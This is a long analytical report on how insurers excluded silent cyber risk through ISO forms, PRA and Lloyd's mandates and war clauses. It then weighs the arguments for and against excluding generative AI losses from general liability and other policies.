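ISO's latest exclusion, CG 40 35, introduced in 2023, is much broader because it depends on the cause of a loss, whereas the 2004 and 2014 exclusions depend on whether electronic data or confidential information was lost. It excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury that result from a "cyber incident", such as unauthorised access, a virus or an attack that floods a system with traffic. Karg (2026), in *In a Shifting Digital-Risk Landscape, Is Your GL Policy Leaving You Exposed?*, gives the example of a hacked industrial control system that injures someone. The older exclusions often left cover for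 that injury, and CG 40 35 removes it. Karg writes that most insurers have adopted this or similar wording, but gives no figures.

*Cover for Cyber and Data* describes the new endorsement as "conditional mandatory", so insurers that follow ISO's rules have less choice than they had in 2014. ISO again offered a way to buy cover back. PropertyCasualty360 lists several endorsements with the same December 2023 edition date that restore liability cover for cyber incidents, subject to their own limits.

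ISO took 22 years to get from a one-sentence definition to a cyber exclusion based on cause. The AI forms use that approach from the start, excluding any kind of injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI.

### Property policies and the London mandates

On the property side, the push came first from Britain. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, set out what it expected in *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017). The PRA's rulebook dates the statement 5 July 2017, eight days after NotPetya. The timing was a coincidence, as the PRA had begun reviewing insurers' cyber exposure in October 2015 and had written to them about its findings in November 2016. The British regulator had therefore identified silent cyber as a problem before NotPetya, the huge loss that is usually said to have led insurers to fix their policies.

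The PRA told insurers to reduce their unintended exposure and suggested that they charge for the risk and cover it explicitly, exclude it, or cap what they would pay. An insurer could also include cyber cover at no extra charge if its board confirmed that someone had properly assessed the possible losses. The PRA wanted policyholders to be more certain of what they had bought, but its main concern was whether insurers could survive the claims. It expected them to test their finances against cyber disasters likely to occur only once in 200 years.

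In May 2018 the PRA surveyed insurers on what they had done about cyber risk. Anna Sweeney, its director of insurance supervision, sent the results to chief executives the following January in *Cyber underwriting risk* (Sweeney, 2019). Almost all the insurers accepted that their traditional policies had considerable silent exposure, which they thought was largest in casualty (liability), financial, motor, and accident and health insurance. They disagreed about property insurance, where some put their exposure at zero and others at the full limits of their policies. The survey came eleven months after NotPetya, which had caused losses mainly under property policies. Sweeney thought much of the disagreement reflected how insurers perceived the risk, although their customers and exclusions also differed.

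Some insurers thought a cyber event could cost as much as a major US natural catastrophe. When the PRA asked why they had not done more, they cited pressure from brokers, difficult market conditions and a lack of data. An insurer that adds an exclusion on its own may lose customers to one that does not. Sweeney gave insurers until mid-2019 to produce an action plan with dates.

Lloyd's of London went further than the PRA. Lloyd's is a market in which many insurers, organised into syndicates, sell cover under common rules, so its managers can order a change that no single insurer would want to make first. On 4 July 2019 it issued bulletin Y5258, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019). Every policy would have to state whether it covered or excluded losses from cyber events, even if its underwriter was willing to pay such claims.

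The rule applied to accidents as well as attacks. It used the PRA's definition of cyber risk, which includes lost data and mistakes. Lloyd's introduced the rule in four phases:

- From 1 January 2020 it applied to insurance for damage to the policyholder's own property. The list included ships, cargo, power stations, fine art and racehorses, and also property in the United States.
- A second phase followed during 2020, when Lloyd's began extending the rule to other kinds of business, with liability insurance and reinsurance still to be brought in.
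- The third deadline fell at the start of 2021.
- The fourth and last phase was complete in July 2021.

In some places local law prevented insurers from changing the wording of their policies. Lloyd's told syndicates to assume that those policies covered cyber when adding up how much they could lose, and left local courts to decide whether they did.

Lloyd's, in *Cyber Underwriting* (2022), a presentation to a committee that advises the US Treasury, reported that 97.2% of its policies had a clause clarifying their cyber cover. That is impressive for a market whose early estimates of its exposure ranged from none to total. The percentage is based on what underwriters confirmed to Lloyd's, and it counts policies that exclude cyber together with policies that cover it, so it does not show how many customers gained or lost cover.

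### The four types of model clause

Insurers could cover some cyber losses and exclude others. The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the underwriters, published model clauses for each kind of business, and its *Lloyd's cyber coverage clarity requirements* (2020) sorts them into four groups. Suppose malware gets into the furniture maker's network. It wipes the order records and disables the controls on a drying kiln, which catches fire and burns down the workshop.

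| Type of clause | How it works | What the furniture maker might recover |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | The policy covers cyber losses | The fire damage and the cost of the records |
| Affirmation with limited exclusion | The policy covers cyber losses except for a named part | The fire damage, if the named part is lost data |
| Exclusion with writeback | The policy excludes cyber losses but restores a named part | The fire damage, if the named part is fire |
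| Full exclusion | The policy excludes cyber losses | Nothing |

The two middle clauses produce the same payment here, but they differ when a loss occurs that nobody foresaw when drafting the policy. If the malware opened the sprinklers instead and soaked the timber, a policy that excluded only lost data would still cover the furniture maker's water damage. A policy with a writeback for fire would not, because the writeback restores cover only for fire. For a new technology, where unforeseen losses are the main worry, the default treatment of unlisted losses could matter more than the list of exceptions.

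The LMA offers these clauses as illustrations, and its members can change them or write their own. By late 2022 the Lloyd's library held more than 300 clauses for use with cyber risks. In May 2025, long after the last deadline, the LMA replaced one of its clauses for banks and other financial institutions with a version that had a longer list of exclusions, according to its *Update to LMA5478 published by LMA Financial Institutions Committee* (2025).

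### Property exclusions in the United States

American property insurers got their standard exclusions from ISO. In 2020 ISO proposed two endorsements excluding cyber incidents, to take effect on 1 December. Insurers using its commercial property programme would have to attach one of them to almost every policy, according to PropertyCasualty360's *ISO Commercial Property and Businessowners Mandatory Cyber Incident Exclusion Endorsements Analysis* (2020). ISO then filed a similar exclusion for businessowners policies, which combine property and liability cover for small firms. It prepared another for policies starting in 2024, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Businessowners Cyber Data Privacy and Electronic Data Endorsements Analyses Part One* (2024).

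ISO's rule was "mandatory" in a different sense from the Lloyd's requirement, because an insurer that dislikes ISO's wording can file its own. ISO's rule also required an exclusion, whereas Lloyd's let insurers either cover or exclude cyber losses. New York's financial regulator took a position closer to the British approach in February 2021, when its Cyber Insurance Risk Framework advised property and casualty insurers to eliminate silent cyber by making clear whether each policy covered cyber losses. The framework was guidance and did not set deadlines as Lloyd's had.

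### The growth of standalone cyber insurance

The separate cyber market is older than any of these exclusions. Lloyd's dates its first cyber policy to 1999, two years before ISO declared that data was not tangible property. The early policies were narrow. ISO was selling its own e-commerce form about ten years before it excluded data breaches from general liability, and by 2014 its information security policy had eight parts covering both the policyholder's own losses and claims by others. Separate cyber coverage was already available when the furniture maker's insurer attached CG 21 06.

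ISO renamed its e-commerce programme the cyber programme in July 2017, a few days after NotPetya, according to PropertyCasualty360's *ISO Commercial Cyber Product Replaced* (2021). It then introduced a standalone policy designed mainly for small and medium-sized firms (PropertyCasualty360, *ISO Commercial Cyber Insurance Policy*, 2018). Insurers across the market were widening their cover. Sweeney's letter mentions cover for lost income, income lost when a supplier's systems failed, and damage to a company's reputation. She was uneasy because insurers were adding cover with little claims data and, in some cases, charging low premiums compared with what they might have to pay.

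The best US figures come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The table combines NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) with the 2025 figures in Hinton (2026), *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*. The first premium column includes premiums of foreign surplus lines insurers that sell cover in the United States.

| Year | Premium, all insurers | Premium, US insurers only | Policies in force |
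|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.07 billion | $2.75 billion | 4.02 million |
| 2021 | $6.54 billion | $4.83 billion | 3.75 million |
| 2022 | $9.69 billion | $7.26 billion | 3.91 million |
| 2023 | $9.84 billion | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million |
| 2024 | $9.14 billion | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million |
| 2025 | $9.46 billion | $7.46 billion | 5.84 million |

Premiums in the separate cyber market more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, mostly because insurers charged more per policy after a surge in ransomware. The increase came just after the new property exclusions arrived, but an influx of businesses seeking replacement cover doesn't explain it, since US insurers had slightly fewer policies in force in 2022 than in 2020. Some companies may have bought bigger policies to replace cover they had lost, but the totals are not detailed enough to tell how many did.

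The market has been much quieter since, though the loss ratio, the share of premium that goes on claims, rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026), the rating agency AM Best noted that this was the first time the ratio had passed 50% since the ransomware surge. Prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row. AM Best also found that third-party claims rose 30%, which makes the final cost harder to predict because lawsuits take years to finish.

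Even the modest growth of 2025 may only reflect one insurer, Beazley, moving a block of business from an offshore company to the United States. AM Best thought premiums were basically flat after adjusting for the move. The NAIC figures support this, since Beazley's US premium rose by about $386 million, slightly more than the $377 million increase for US insurers as a whole.

Some published figures for the US cyber insurance market are far too high. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey put it at $16.6 billion, but the NAIC has never recorded as much as $10 billion. Their number is almost certainly a world figure, because Munich Re, a reinsurer, estimated that the world total passed $16 billion in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026).

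"Standalone" is also a slightly misleading name for this market, because most US cyber policies, by number, are endorsements that add a small amount of cyber cover to another business policy. Hinton puts them at 62.8% of policies in 2025 but only 3.9% of premium. (Hemenway (2026), in *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements*, gives nearly 53%, but the higher figure fits better with the 55% recorded for 2024 and the rapid growth in endorsements since.) Insurers removed cyber from ordinary policies, then added a little of it back with its own price and limit. Policies written specifically for cyber bring in nearly all the premium, and surplus lines insurers write most of that business, largely outside the states' form-filing requirements.

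Cyber insurance has not reached most of the businesses that might need it. NAIC's latest report cites an estimate by the reinsurer Swiss Re that only 10% to 20% of small and medium-sized businesses buy cyber cover, and another estimate that insurance pays for about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. The 1% figure is rough because nobody measures these losses well. It also doesn't measure how much cover the exclusions removed, because the total includes losses that no insurer would cover and that silent cover would never have paid for. Still, after more than 25 years of cyber insurance, a small firm that loses its silent cover probably has nothing in its place unless its insurer added an endorsement. The market for AI cover is developing faster, but from a much smaller base.

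A cyber policy does not guarantee payment, either. In 2024 US insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without paying anything and 9,941 with a payment. Many of the unpaid claims were probably precautionary reports or losses too small to exceed the deductible, the part of a loss the customer pays first. Excess policies accounted for 10,802 of the unpaid claims. But Hinton notes that standard cyber policies also often exclude or sharply limit cover for fraud in which someone tricks an employee into sending money, and leave it to a separate crime policy.

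### State-backed attacks

Businesses that bought cyber insurance soon faced a new exclusion in their policies. According to Sweeney, insurers' stress tests had suggested that one very bad event could cost several times a year's cyber premiums. An attack by a government seemed a likely cause. The war clause most commonly used at Lloyd's dated from 1938. In November 2021 the LMA published four modern war clauses for cyber policies, a month before the trial judge in the Merck case criticised insurers for keeping their old clause.

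On 16 August 2022, Lloyd's required standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks from 31 March 2023, unless it agreed otherwise, as Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) explains. The exclusion had to apply at least to attacks that significantly impair a state's security or ability to function. It also had to specify whether the policy covered computers outside the affected country, and how the insurer and the customer would agree on which state was responsible.

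Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) shows that even a carefully drafted clause can leave much room for argument. It excludes losses from a cyber operation that turns a country into an "impacted state", but not losses on computers physically outside that country. If Merck had held a cyber policy with this wording in 2017, and Ukraine had counted as the impacted state, Merck would have lost cover for its machines there but kept it for its machines in the United States, where most of its losses arose.

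But the clause also excludes losses from a cyber operation "carried out as part of a war", and the exception for computers elsewhere does not apply to that exclusion. Russian-backed forces had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014. Munich Re could have argued that NotPetya was part of that war, and Merck would still have had to litigate much the same question.

Syndicates responded with various clauses, which Lloyd's sorted into seven types to track them. Lloyd's updated its rules for these clauses in May 2024 in Turk (2024), *State backed cyber attack wordings*. The strictest type excludes every state-backed attack, in war or peace. Others exclude only attacks that form part of a war or that seriously impair a state, and some of those exclusions don't apply to computers outside the impaired state. Lloyd's accepted all of these types, so two customers hit by the same malware could both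 have compliant policies but only one be covered.

From July 2024, Lloyd's banned policies that had no suitable clause. From January 2025, it also banned a type of policy that would have covered a company like Merck even if the attack was part of a war, as long as the company's computers were outside the countries at war. A syndicate that still wanted to offer that cover had to grant it expressly, for example in a separate product.

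Lloyd's had promised that robust wording would reduce the risk of disputes. Today's General Counsel's *Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (2022) reports that some observers expected it to increase that risk, because it is so hard to determine whether a government was behind an attack. Anderson Kill, a firm that represents policyholders, objected in *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2022) that Lloyd's was trying to broaden the traditional war exclusion when adequate cyber cover was already hard to find. These predictions came from people with clients to represent, and only a claim after a major state attack would properly test them. The New Jersey court in the Merck case was able to rule without deciding whether Russia was responsible, but a court applying the new clauses may have to decide whether a state was behind the attack.

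According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft (2024), some syndicates thought the 2022 rule made them uncompetitive because insurers outside Lloyd's did not have to follow it. Munich Re supported the exclusion, but other insurers did not necessarily share its view. A customer who disliked the new clause at Lloyd's could look elsewhere for an insurer that had not adopted one.

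## The insurers' case for excluding AI early

ISO took 22 years to address cyber risk, but it published its exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Defenders of this speed usually argue that insurers moved too slowly on cyber, paid claims for risks they had never charged for, and would be foolish to do so again. Lawyers, journalists and policy researchers make this argument more often than insurers, who have said little publicly about cyber when explaining their plans for AI.

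### What insurers and Verisk have said

AIG told Illinois regulators to expect more claims from a technology as wide-ranging as generative AI, but said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which summarises the Financial Times report, says AIG wanted the exclusions available as claims grew in number and size. AIG was therefore asking for the option to exclude AI later, based on a forecast of more claims. The Decoder adds that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley warned of billions of dollars in liability claims from chatbots and AI agents. Insurance Journal could not reach Berkley for comment on its "absolute" exclusion in July 2026.

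A longer account comes from Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a guide that Chubb's European arm produced for corporate customers in April 2026. Chubb lists six ways in which AI changes losses:

- Errors spread faster than people can respond.
- One mistake repeats across hundreds or thousands of decisions.
- Nobody can easily explain why a system acted as it did, so lawsuits cost more to defend.
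- Businesses depend on a chain of suppliers they don't control.
- Attackers can feed a system false information.
- Courts and customers may treat a system's output as if an employee had produced it.

Legal costs matter particularly for general liability, because the insurer pays for the lawyers. But Chubb concludes that customers should treat AI as a "multiplier of existing insured perils", which is at least as good a reason to charge more as to exclude AI. In its guide, Chubb also urges customers to clarify their policies "before exclusions and claims precedents harden." That advice is sensible but odd from an insurer that has itself asked US states for exclusions.

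Mosaic, a specialist insurer, came closest to saying that it cannot price the risk. According to Tom's Hardware, it told the Financial Times that the outputs of large language models were too unpredictable for traditional underwriting and called them "a black box". Mosaic sells cover for AI-enhanced software but has declined to insure risks from models like ChatGPT.

Verisk drafts forms and does not pay claims, so its argument is different. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Insurance Journal that AI would introduce exposures nobody had contemplated, and that insurers wanted flexibility to deal with them. Without exclusions, he said, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk." Suppose an insurer is nervous about the furniture maker's AI design tool. If the insurer can exclude AI, the furniture maker loses cover for a chair that collapses because of a bad AI design,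 but keeps cover for a customer who trips in the showroom. Without the exclusion, the insurer might refuse to renew the policy, and the furniture maker would lose both.

Lam's argument is plausible for customers who rely heavily on AI but less convincing for others. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) reports that competition for liability business has made insurers reluctant to reduce cover, and that its sources did not often see US insurers using the new exclusions. An insurer that won't risk annoying a customer by adding an exclusion is unlikely to turn that customer away altogether. That could change after a few large AI claims, or once competition eases.

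None of AIG's reported reasons, Chubb's guide or Lam's interview mentions silent cyber. Most of the comparisons come from outsiders. Lyons discusses the exclusions under the heading "A Familiar Playbook", and Jones Day likens them to what the industry attempted with pollution and cyber. *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026), a trade commentary in Risk & Insurance, says "We did this with cyber". PYMNTS headed its account of the filings "Carriers Signal They Cannot Price the Risk", but that is its own wording, not a statement by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb or Travelers.

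CSIS goes further and calls cyber the dominant "mental model" in the industry. The companies it cites, including CFC, Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo, all sell AI cover. They may well be copying the specialists who built the cyber market, but their plans are weak evidence of why other insurers filed exclusions.

Insurers may also have a tactical reason to avoid the comparison. The term "silent AI" implies that existing policies cover AI losses. If an insurer used it with a regulator, a policyholder's lawyer could quote it to argue for coverage.

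### Why an insurer would act before the claims arrive

Insurers may seldom make the argument from cyber themselves, but it deserves consideration. The argument starts with pricing. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 small manufacturers and expects 100 claims a year, averaging $40,000 each. It expects to pay $4 million in claims, so it needs $400 from each customer before adding its expenses and profit. If AI tools cause another 25 claims a year of the same size, it needs $500 from each customer but has collected only $400. The insurer pays the extra $1 million out of its profit or capital.

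The missing amount could be larger if AI also makes each loss bigger. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated AI vision system on a production line, which lets through a whole run of defective goods where there might otherwise have been one bad unit. The ISO exclusion may not apply to this example, though, since the system only sorts products and creates no content.

Lockton Re's finding that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks supports this part of the argument. Lockton's *Ready or Not*, an introduction to a paper on AI and insurance risk, also describes the industry's understanding of the risks as "still limited." But the lack of a price for AI does not prove that premiums are too low. General liability insurers usually base premiums on the past claims of similar businesses and don't price each tool in a workshop separately. If AI replaces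 some human mistakes while causing new ones, total claims might not change much, though Lockton Re's finding shows that insurers have not checked whether this is the case.

An insurer loses money on a risk it did not count only if the policy covers that risk, and courts have often sided with policyholders when a policy does not mention a risk. In the Merck case, the New Jersey judges read the war exclusion narrowly, and the trial judge faulted the insurers for not updating its wording.

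That reasoning could be used against insurers now. AIG has already told a regulator that it expects AI claims to increase. If an insurer says this in 2025, leaves its policies unchanged and then argues in 2030 that they were never meant to cover AI, a judge could easily ask why it didn't say so in the policy. Filing an exclusion and not attaching it might be worse, since a policyholder could argue that the insurer had the wording ready and chose not to use it.

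A policy's silence on a risk does not always help the policyholder, as Sony found in New York. In *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, written for the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re with MIT and Testudo, Hill and Pocock warn businesses that traditional policies may not recognise or respond to some AI liabilities. Testudo sells alternative cover, so it has an interest in businesses believing this. If they are right, the insurers' case is weaker, because an insurer has less need to exclude a loss its policy wouldn't have paid for. Insurers are most exposed to ordinary claims that happen to involve AI, such as those over the furniture maker's slogan or its collapsed chair.

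Timing is the strongest part of the argument. A general liability policy typically covers injury or damage that happens during the policy year, even if the lawsuit comes years later. By then the insurer can raise the premium or add an exclusion only on future policies. The furniture maker might use an AI tool to design a chair in 2026, sell it the same year and hear from an injured customer's lawyer in 2028.

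Insurance Insider reports that data on AI liability claims have barely begun to appear. Those claims will add to the ones from 2022 to 2025 that are already costing insurers more than they had expected, because of rising court awards and investors who fund lawsuits. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes another source of delay, which the RAND researchers call legal shock. A court ruling or enforcement action can suddenly make companies liable for something that many of them have been doing with AI for years, and insurers would see no sign of the problem in their claims beforehand.

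An insurer that waits for good data may have sold several years of underpriced policies by the time the data arrive. Insurers told the Prudential Regulation Authority that a lack of data was one reason they had done so little about silent cyber. With AI, insurers are treating a lack of data as a reason to act.

The argument about delayed claims is a persuasive account of how a liability insurer can get into trouble, but it is less secure as a lesson from cyber. The largest measured cyber losses fell on property policies, not general liability. Companies such as Merck and Mondelez also reported their NotPetya losses soon after the attack, without waiting for anyone to sue them, so NotPetya does not support the argument.

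### The nine tests of insurability

Insurers exclude some risks because they misjudged the price and others because they doubt that any price would work. Insurance economists often use nine tests from Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks* to examine whether a risk falls into the second group. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied these tests to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, an October 2025 report for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers. The chart of gaps in corporate policies comes from the same report.

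| Test | What an insurer needs | The assessment of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance and with some predictability | Hard to judge, because few users check outputs systematically |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst case | Failures in healthcare or finance could be catastrophic |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Fines or misinformation could make losses unusually large |
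| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate the risk | Little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The customer doesn't know far more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to verify how customers manage AI |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers the claims and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | The maximum payout is high enough to be useful | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
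| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased content raises ethical objections |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

In their summary, Jia and colleagues name the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry as the three problems that stand out. CSIS relies on this assessment but reports it inconsistently, saying in one place that generative AI is under strain on five further tests and in another that it is at risk on six. It also lists loss frequency instead of average loss as an outright failure, although Jia and colleagues expect the frequency problem to ease.

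The most serious ratings are all for actuarial tests, which concern whether an insurer can estimate and bear the losses, and not for tests of law or public policy. Jia and colleagues describe their ratings as inherently subjective and open to debate, so the count of three failures in nine tests is less exact than it sounds. The ratings also cover generative AI as a whole, while the ISO exclusions concern one type of policy, usually with a fixed limit. The three failures don't all apply equally well to that policy.

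The maximum possible loss is a smaller problem for any single general liability policy than for AI in general. If the furniture maker's policy has a $1 million limit, the insurer will not pay $50 million in damages, whatever the AI tool does. The maximum loss becomes a serious concern if one failure triggers thousands of policies at once, or if the customer is an AI developer. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of insurers. Its insurance had also not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These are good reasons for an insurer to be careful about Anthropic, but much weaker reasons to exclude AI claims from the policy of a carpenter who uses one of its models to write advertisements.

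Jia and colleagues base their conclusion about average loss on little evidence. They acknowledge that historical data is limited and that losses could vary widely by industry and type of failure. Nobody has measured the average, so they are judging how large losses could be. Several of their examples, such as regulatory fines and large misinformation campaigns, are also not claims a small business would normally send to its general liability insurer.

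Information asymmetry is the most convincing of the three, and CSIS considers it the most fundamental. An insurer usually can't see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for or whether anyone checks the results. The customer may become careless once insured, which economists call moral hazard. Customers with the riskiest systems may also be the most eager to buy, which is adverse selection. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, firms that used generative AI often, or had suffered severe failures with it, wanted insurance more than others did, which is a sign of adverse selection.

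AI may be harder to insure than cyber on this test. In a contribution to the Geneva Association report, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine points out that insurers can often assess a company's cyber risk from public data and have fairly well-established security scores. AI mostly operates inside companies, where outsiders learn little about it, and the danger may come from the product itself as well as from an attacker. Asaka uses this contrast to show why an insurer's experience with cyber may not be enough.

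But adverse selection is mainly a problem when customers choose whether to buy cover for a particular risk. Most businesses buy general liability insurance for reasons unrelated to AI, so customers who use AI carefully buy it along with those who don't. Moving AI losses into a separate policy could make adverse selection worse, because the firms most worried about their AI would be the first to buy. Moral hazard and the difficulty of checking customers' systems would remain problems either way.

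The assessment also supports limiting an exclusion to generative AI, as ISO did, but gives no reason to exclude AI of every kind, as Berkley did. Jia and colleagues found traditional AI, which sorts data or makes predictions within a narrow task, relatively insurable because its risks are more predictable and the law on them is more settled.

Jia and colleagues advise insurers to define the boundaries of the risk and start testing cover now, in small amounts, without waiting for perfect data. They don't recommend exclusion as the answer either. They also cite cyber as a precedent, but they look to its beginnings in the late 1990s, when insurers sold narrow policies with very low limits and learned from the claims. An insurer could follow this advice by removing AI from its general liability policy and selling a small amount of AI cover separately. If it only excluded AI, it would follow just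 half of the advice, because it would not be testing cover.

### Whether exclusion is just easier than underwriting

Critics reply that insurers are avoiding work. Underwriting means assessing a customer's risk and setting a price and conditions to suit it, whereas an exclusion requires no knowledge of the customer. CSIS says it doesn't blame insurers and thinks they are responding rationally to troubling data, but it accuses the industry of regulating AI "by withdrawal". John Doyle of Marsh, whose firm makes its money by arranging cover, has called for a more nuanced approach than a broad exclusion, according to Saini.

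The critics can point to insurers that assess or cover AI risks as evidence that exclusion is not the only option. CSIS reports that Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool it has evaluated itself, and that Beazley's underwriters ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI. The cyber insurer Coalition added cover in March 2024 for AI-related security failures and for payments that deepfakes trick a company into making, according to Hinton. Chubb has agreed to cover certain AI incidents but excludes events that could affect many customers at once, Tom's Hardware reports.

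Insurers can fairly answer that most of these methods cost too much for ordinary customers. Munich Re can test one mortgage tool because the contract is about that tool. A general liability insurer with 10,000 small manufacturers would have to examine thousands of tools, many of them hidden inside office software, and inspecting one firm's systems could cost more than that firm's annual premium. Independent certificates might lower the cost, but Asaka notes that AI has no established certification system and that methods for judging how well a company governs its AI are still immature.

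Asking questions costs an insurer much less than inspecting systems. At renewal, the furniture maker's insurer could ask whether the firm uses AI to design chairs or only to write advertisements, and whether a person checks the results. It could then attach CG 40 47 if the answers were alarming, or the narrower CG 40 48 if only the advertising worried it. The case for excluding AI early is therefore stronger for an insurer that uses the forms selectively, as Lam's comments on underwriting flexibility imply, than for one that adds them to every policy.

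The critics' most damaging point is that excluding AI may keep insurers from gathering the data they say they lack. An insurer learns what a risk costs largely by paying claims, so one that excludes AI may know little more about the cost in 2030 than it does today. Silent cover is not a reliable source of data either. *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the insurer's view that confirmed AI claims understate exposure because many losses are hidden in cyber, D&O and liability policies. If the furniture maker's insurer pays for the AI-written slogan and records it as an ordinary advertising claim, the payment adds nothing to its data on AI losses.

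## The case that existing policies can carry AI losses

Many brokers, policyholders' lawyers and academics think insurers hardly need AI exclusions, because AI mostly causes harms that their policies have covered for decades. If the furniture maker's chair collapses because an AI tool misjudged the strength of a joint, the injury and the lawsuit are much the same as if an employee had made the mistake. Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025) argue that general liability policies should apply equally when AI causes the injury or damage.

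Saini reports that Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, describes one category of AI risk as an "elaboration or an evolution of an existing risk or peril". In his second category, AI exposes flaws in existing insurance products, and insurers could adapt those products. He is open to the possibility that some risks are entirely unique to AI, but he isn't certain that any are. Alexandra Bretschneider, who leads the cyber practice at Johnson Kendall Johnson, says in Davis's *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance* that the industry already has "the bones" to cover AI losses. She sees no value in a policy that pays when a human tricks an employee but not when a deepfake does.

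### Abraham and Sharkey's argument

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that several kinds of liability policy already cover AI silently. They also expect the small amount of affirmative AI cover on sale to grow as cyber insurance did.

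Abraham and Sharkey want courts to anticipate the growth of insurance that expressly covers AI losses. A judge deciding whether businesses should be liable for a new kind of harm might worry that nobody could insure against it. If such cover is likely to develop, today's shortage is a weak reason to limit liability.

They also recommend analysing AI liability by type of harm. A court that holds the furniture maker liable for the collapsed chair is ruling on bodily injury, and need not rule on an AI tool that defames a competitor or rejects job applicants because of their age. Insurance can be analysed the same way, since different policies cover those harms. Whether "AI" is insurable is too broad a question to answer, but it is fairly easy to answer whether a general liability insurer can cover injuries from badly designed chairs.

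The figures on AI lawsuits support this approach. CSIS explains insurers' retreat partly by a 978% rise in US generative AI lawsuits between 2021 and 2025. A Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal gives the same growth figure, but it found that patent claims made up 11.9% of cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and privacy and similar personal claims 10.2%. Alana McMullin, the insurance disputes lawyer, says discrimination, consumer protection and securities claims are also common. Few of these claims resemble the chair claim, so the growth in lawsuits is a poor reason to remove bodily injury cover from a carpenter's policy.

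Abraham and Sharkey's claim about silent cover was safer when they first made it. The draft of their essay (Sharkey and Abraham 2025) is dated 4 November 2025, two months before ISO's AI exclusions became available. Thousands of filings since then have given insurers the right to remove silent cover at the next renewal. The argument still holds for policies without an exclusion, which probably remain the largest group.

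Cyber is also a less encouraging model than the essay suggests. The separate cyber insurance market grew, but most small firms never bought a policy, even as insurers were removing silent cover. If AI insurance develops the same way, large companies may be well covered while the furniture maker has less cover than it had in 2025.

Even without an exclusion, a general liability policy may not pay. It covers injury from an "occurrence", which usually means an accident, and SDV's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* treats whether AI-related injury claims meet this requirement as an open question. Other academics are more concerned than Abraham and Sharkey. Henson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, finds that courts are starting to let suits over harmful algorithms past the early stages, and argues that this makes the need for affirmative cover more urgent.

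### What brokers and policyholders' lawyers object to

Ryan Griffin, who arranges cyber insurance for large companies, wrote in Risk & Insurance in July 2026 that "most AI-related losses are already covered." He made an exception for general liability, where some insurers had begun filing exclusions. He also thought businesses were mostly uninsured when an AI tool failed to do its job. If the furniture maker pays for a design tool and wastes a month's timber on its useless plans, nobody has sued and no ordinary policy is likely to pay.

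Griffin went too far in saying that E&O, D&O and cyber policies have no AI exclusions. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is for D&O and E&O policies, and Bretschneider has seen similar language in employment and crime insurance. By November 2026, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through E&O as well as general liability. Griffin's claim is better supported for cyber policies. Bretschneider says some cyber insurers have added endorsements to confirm that they still cover attacks in which the attacker uses AI.

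Griffin is also suspicious of the cyber precedent. He describes the property exclusions that followed NotPetya as "an exclusion to prop up a new product line", and says buyers were furious. Insurers did benefit from charging separately for cover that some customers had been getting for free. But in London the regulator and Lloyd's pushed insurers to act, and in the United States the exclusions did not bring a rush of new cyber customers.

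Lawyers for policyholders object mainly to how much coverage the exclusions could remove. Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* points out that this could include software that companies used years before ChatGPT. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026) criticises wording that excludes any claim "in any way involving" generative AI. If the furniture maker's salesman used a chatbot to write the email that sold the chair, an insurer could argue that the injury claim involved AI.

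Policyholder Pulse sets out several arguments that a business could use against a broad exclusion:

- **Courts may refuse to let an exclusion "swallow" the policy.** If a company uses AI in its marketing, deliveries and hiring, an exclusion for anything connected with AI could leave it with almost no insurance. Many courts will not read an exclusion that way.
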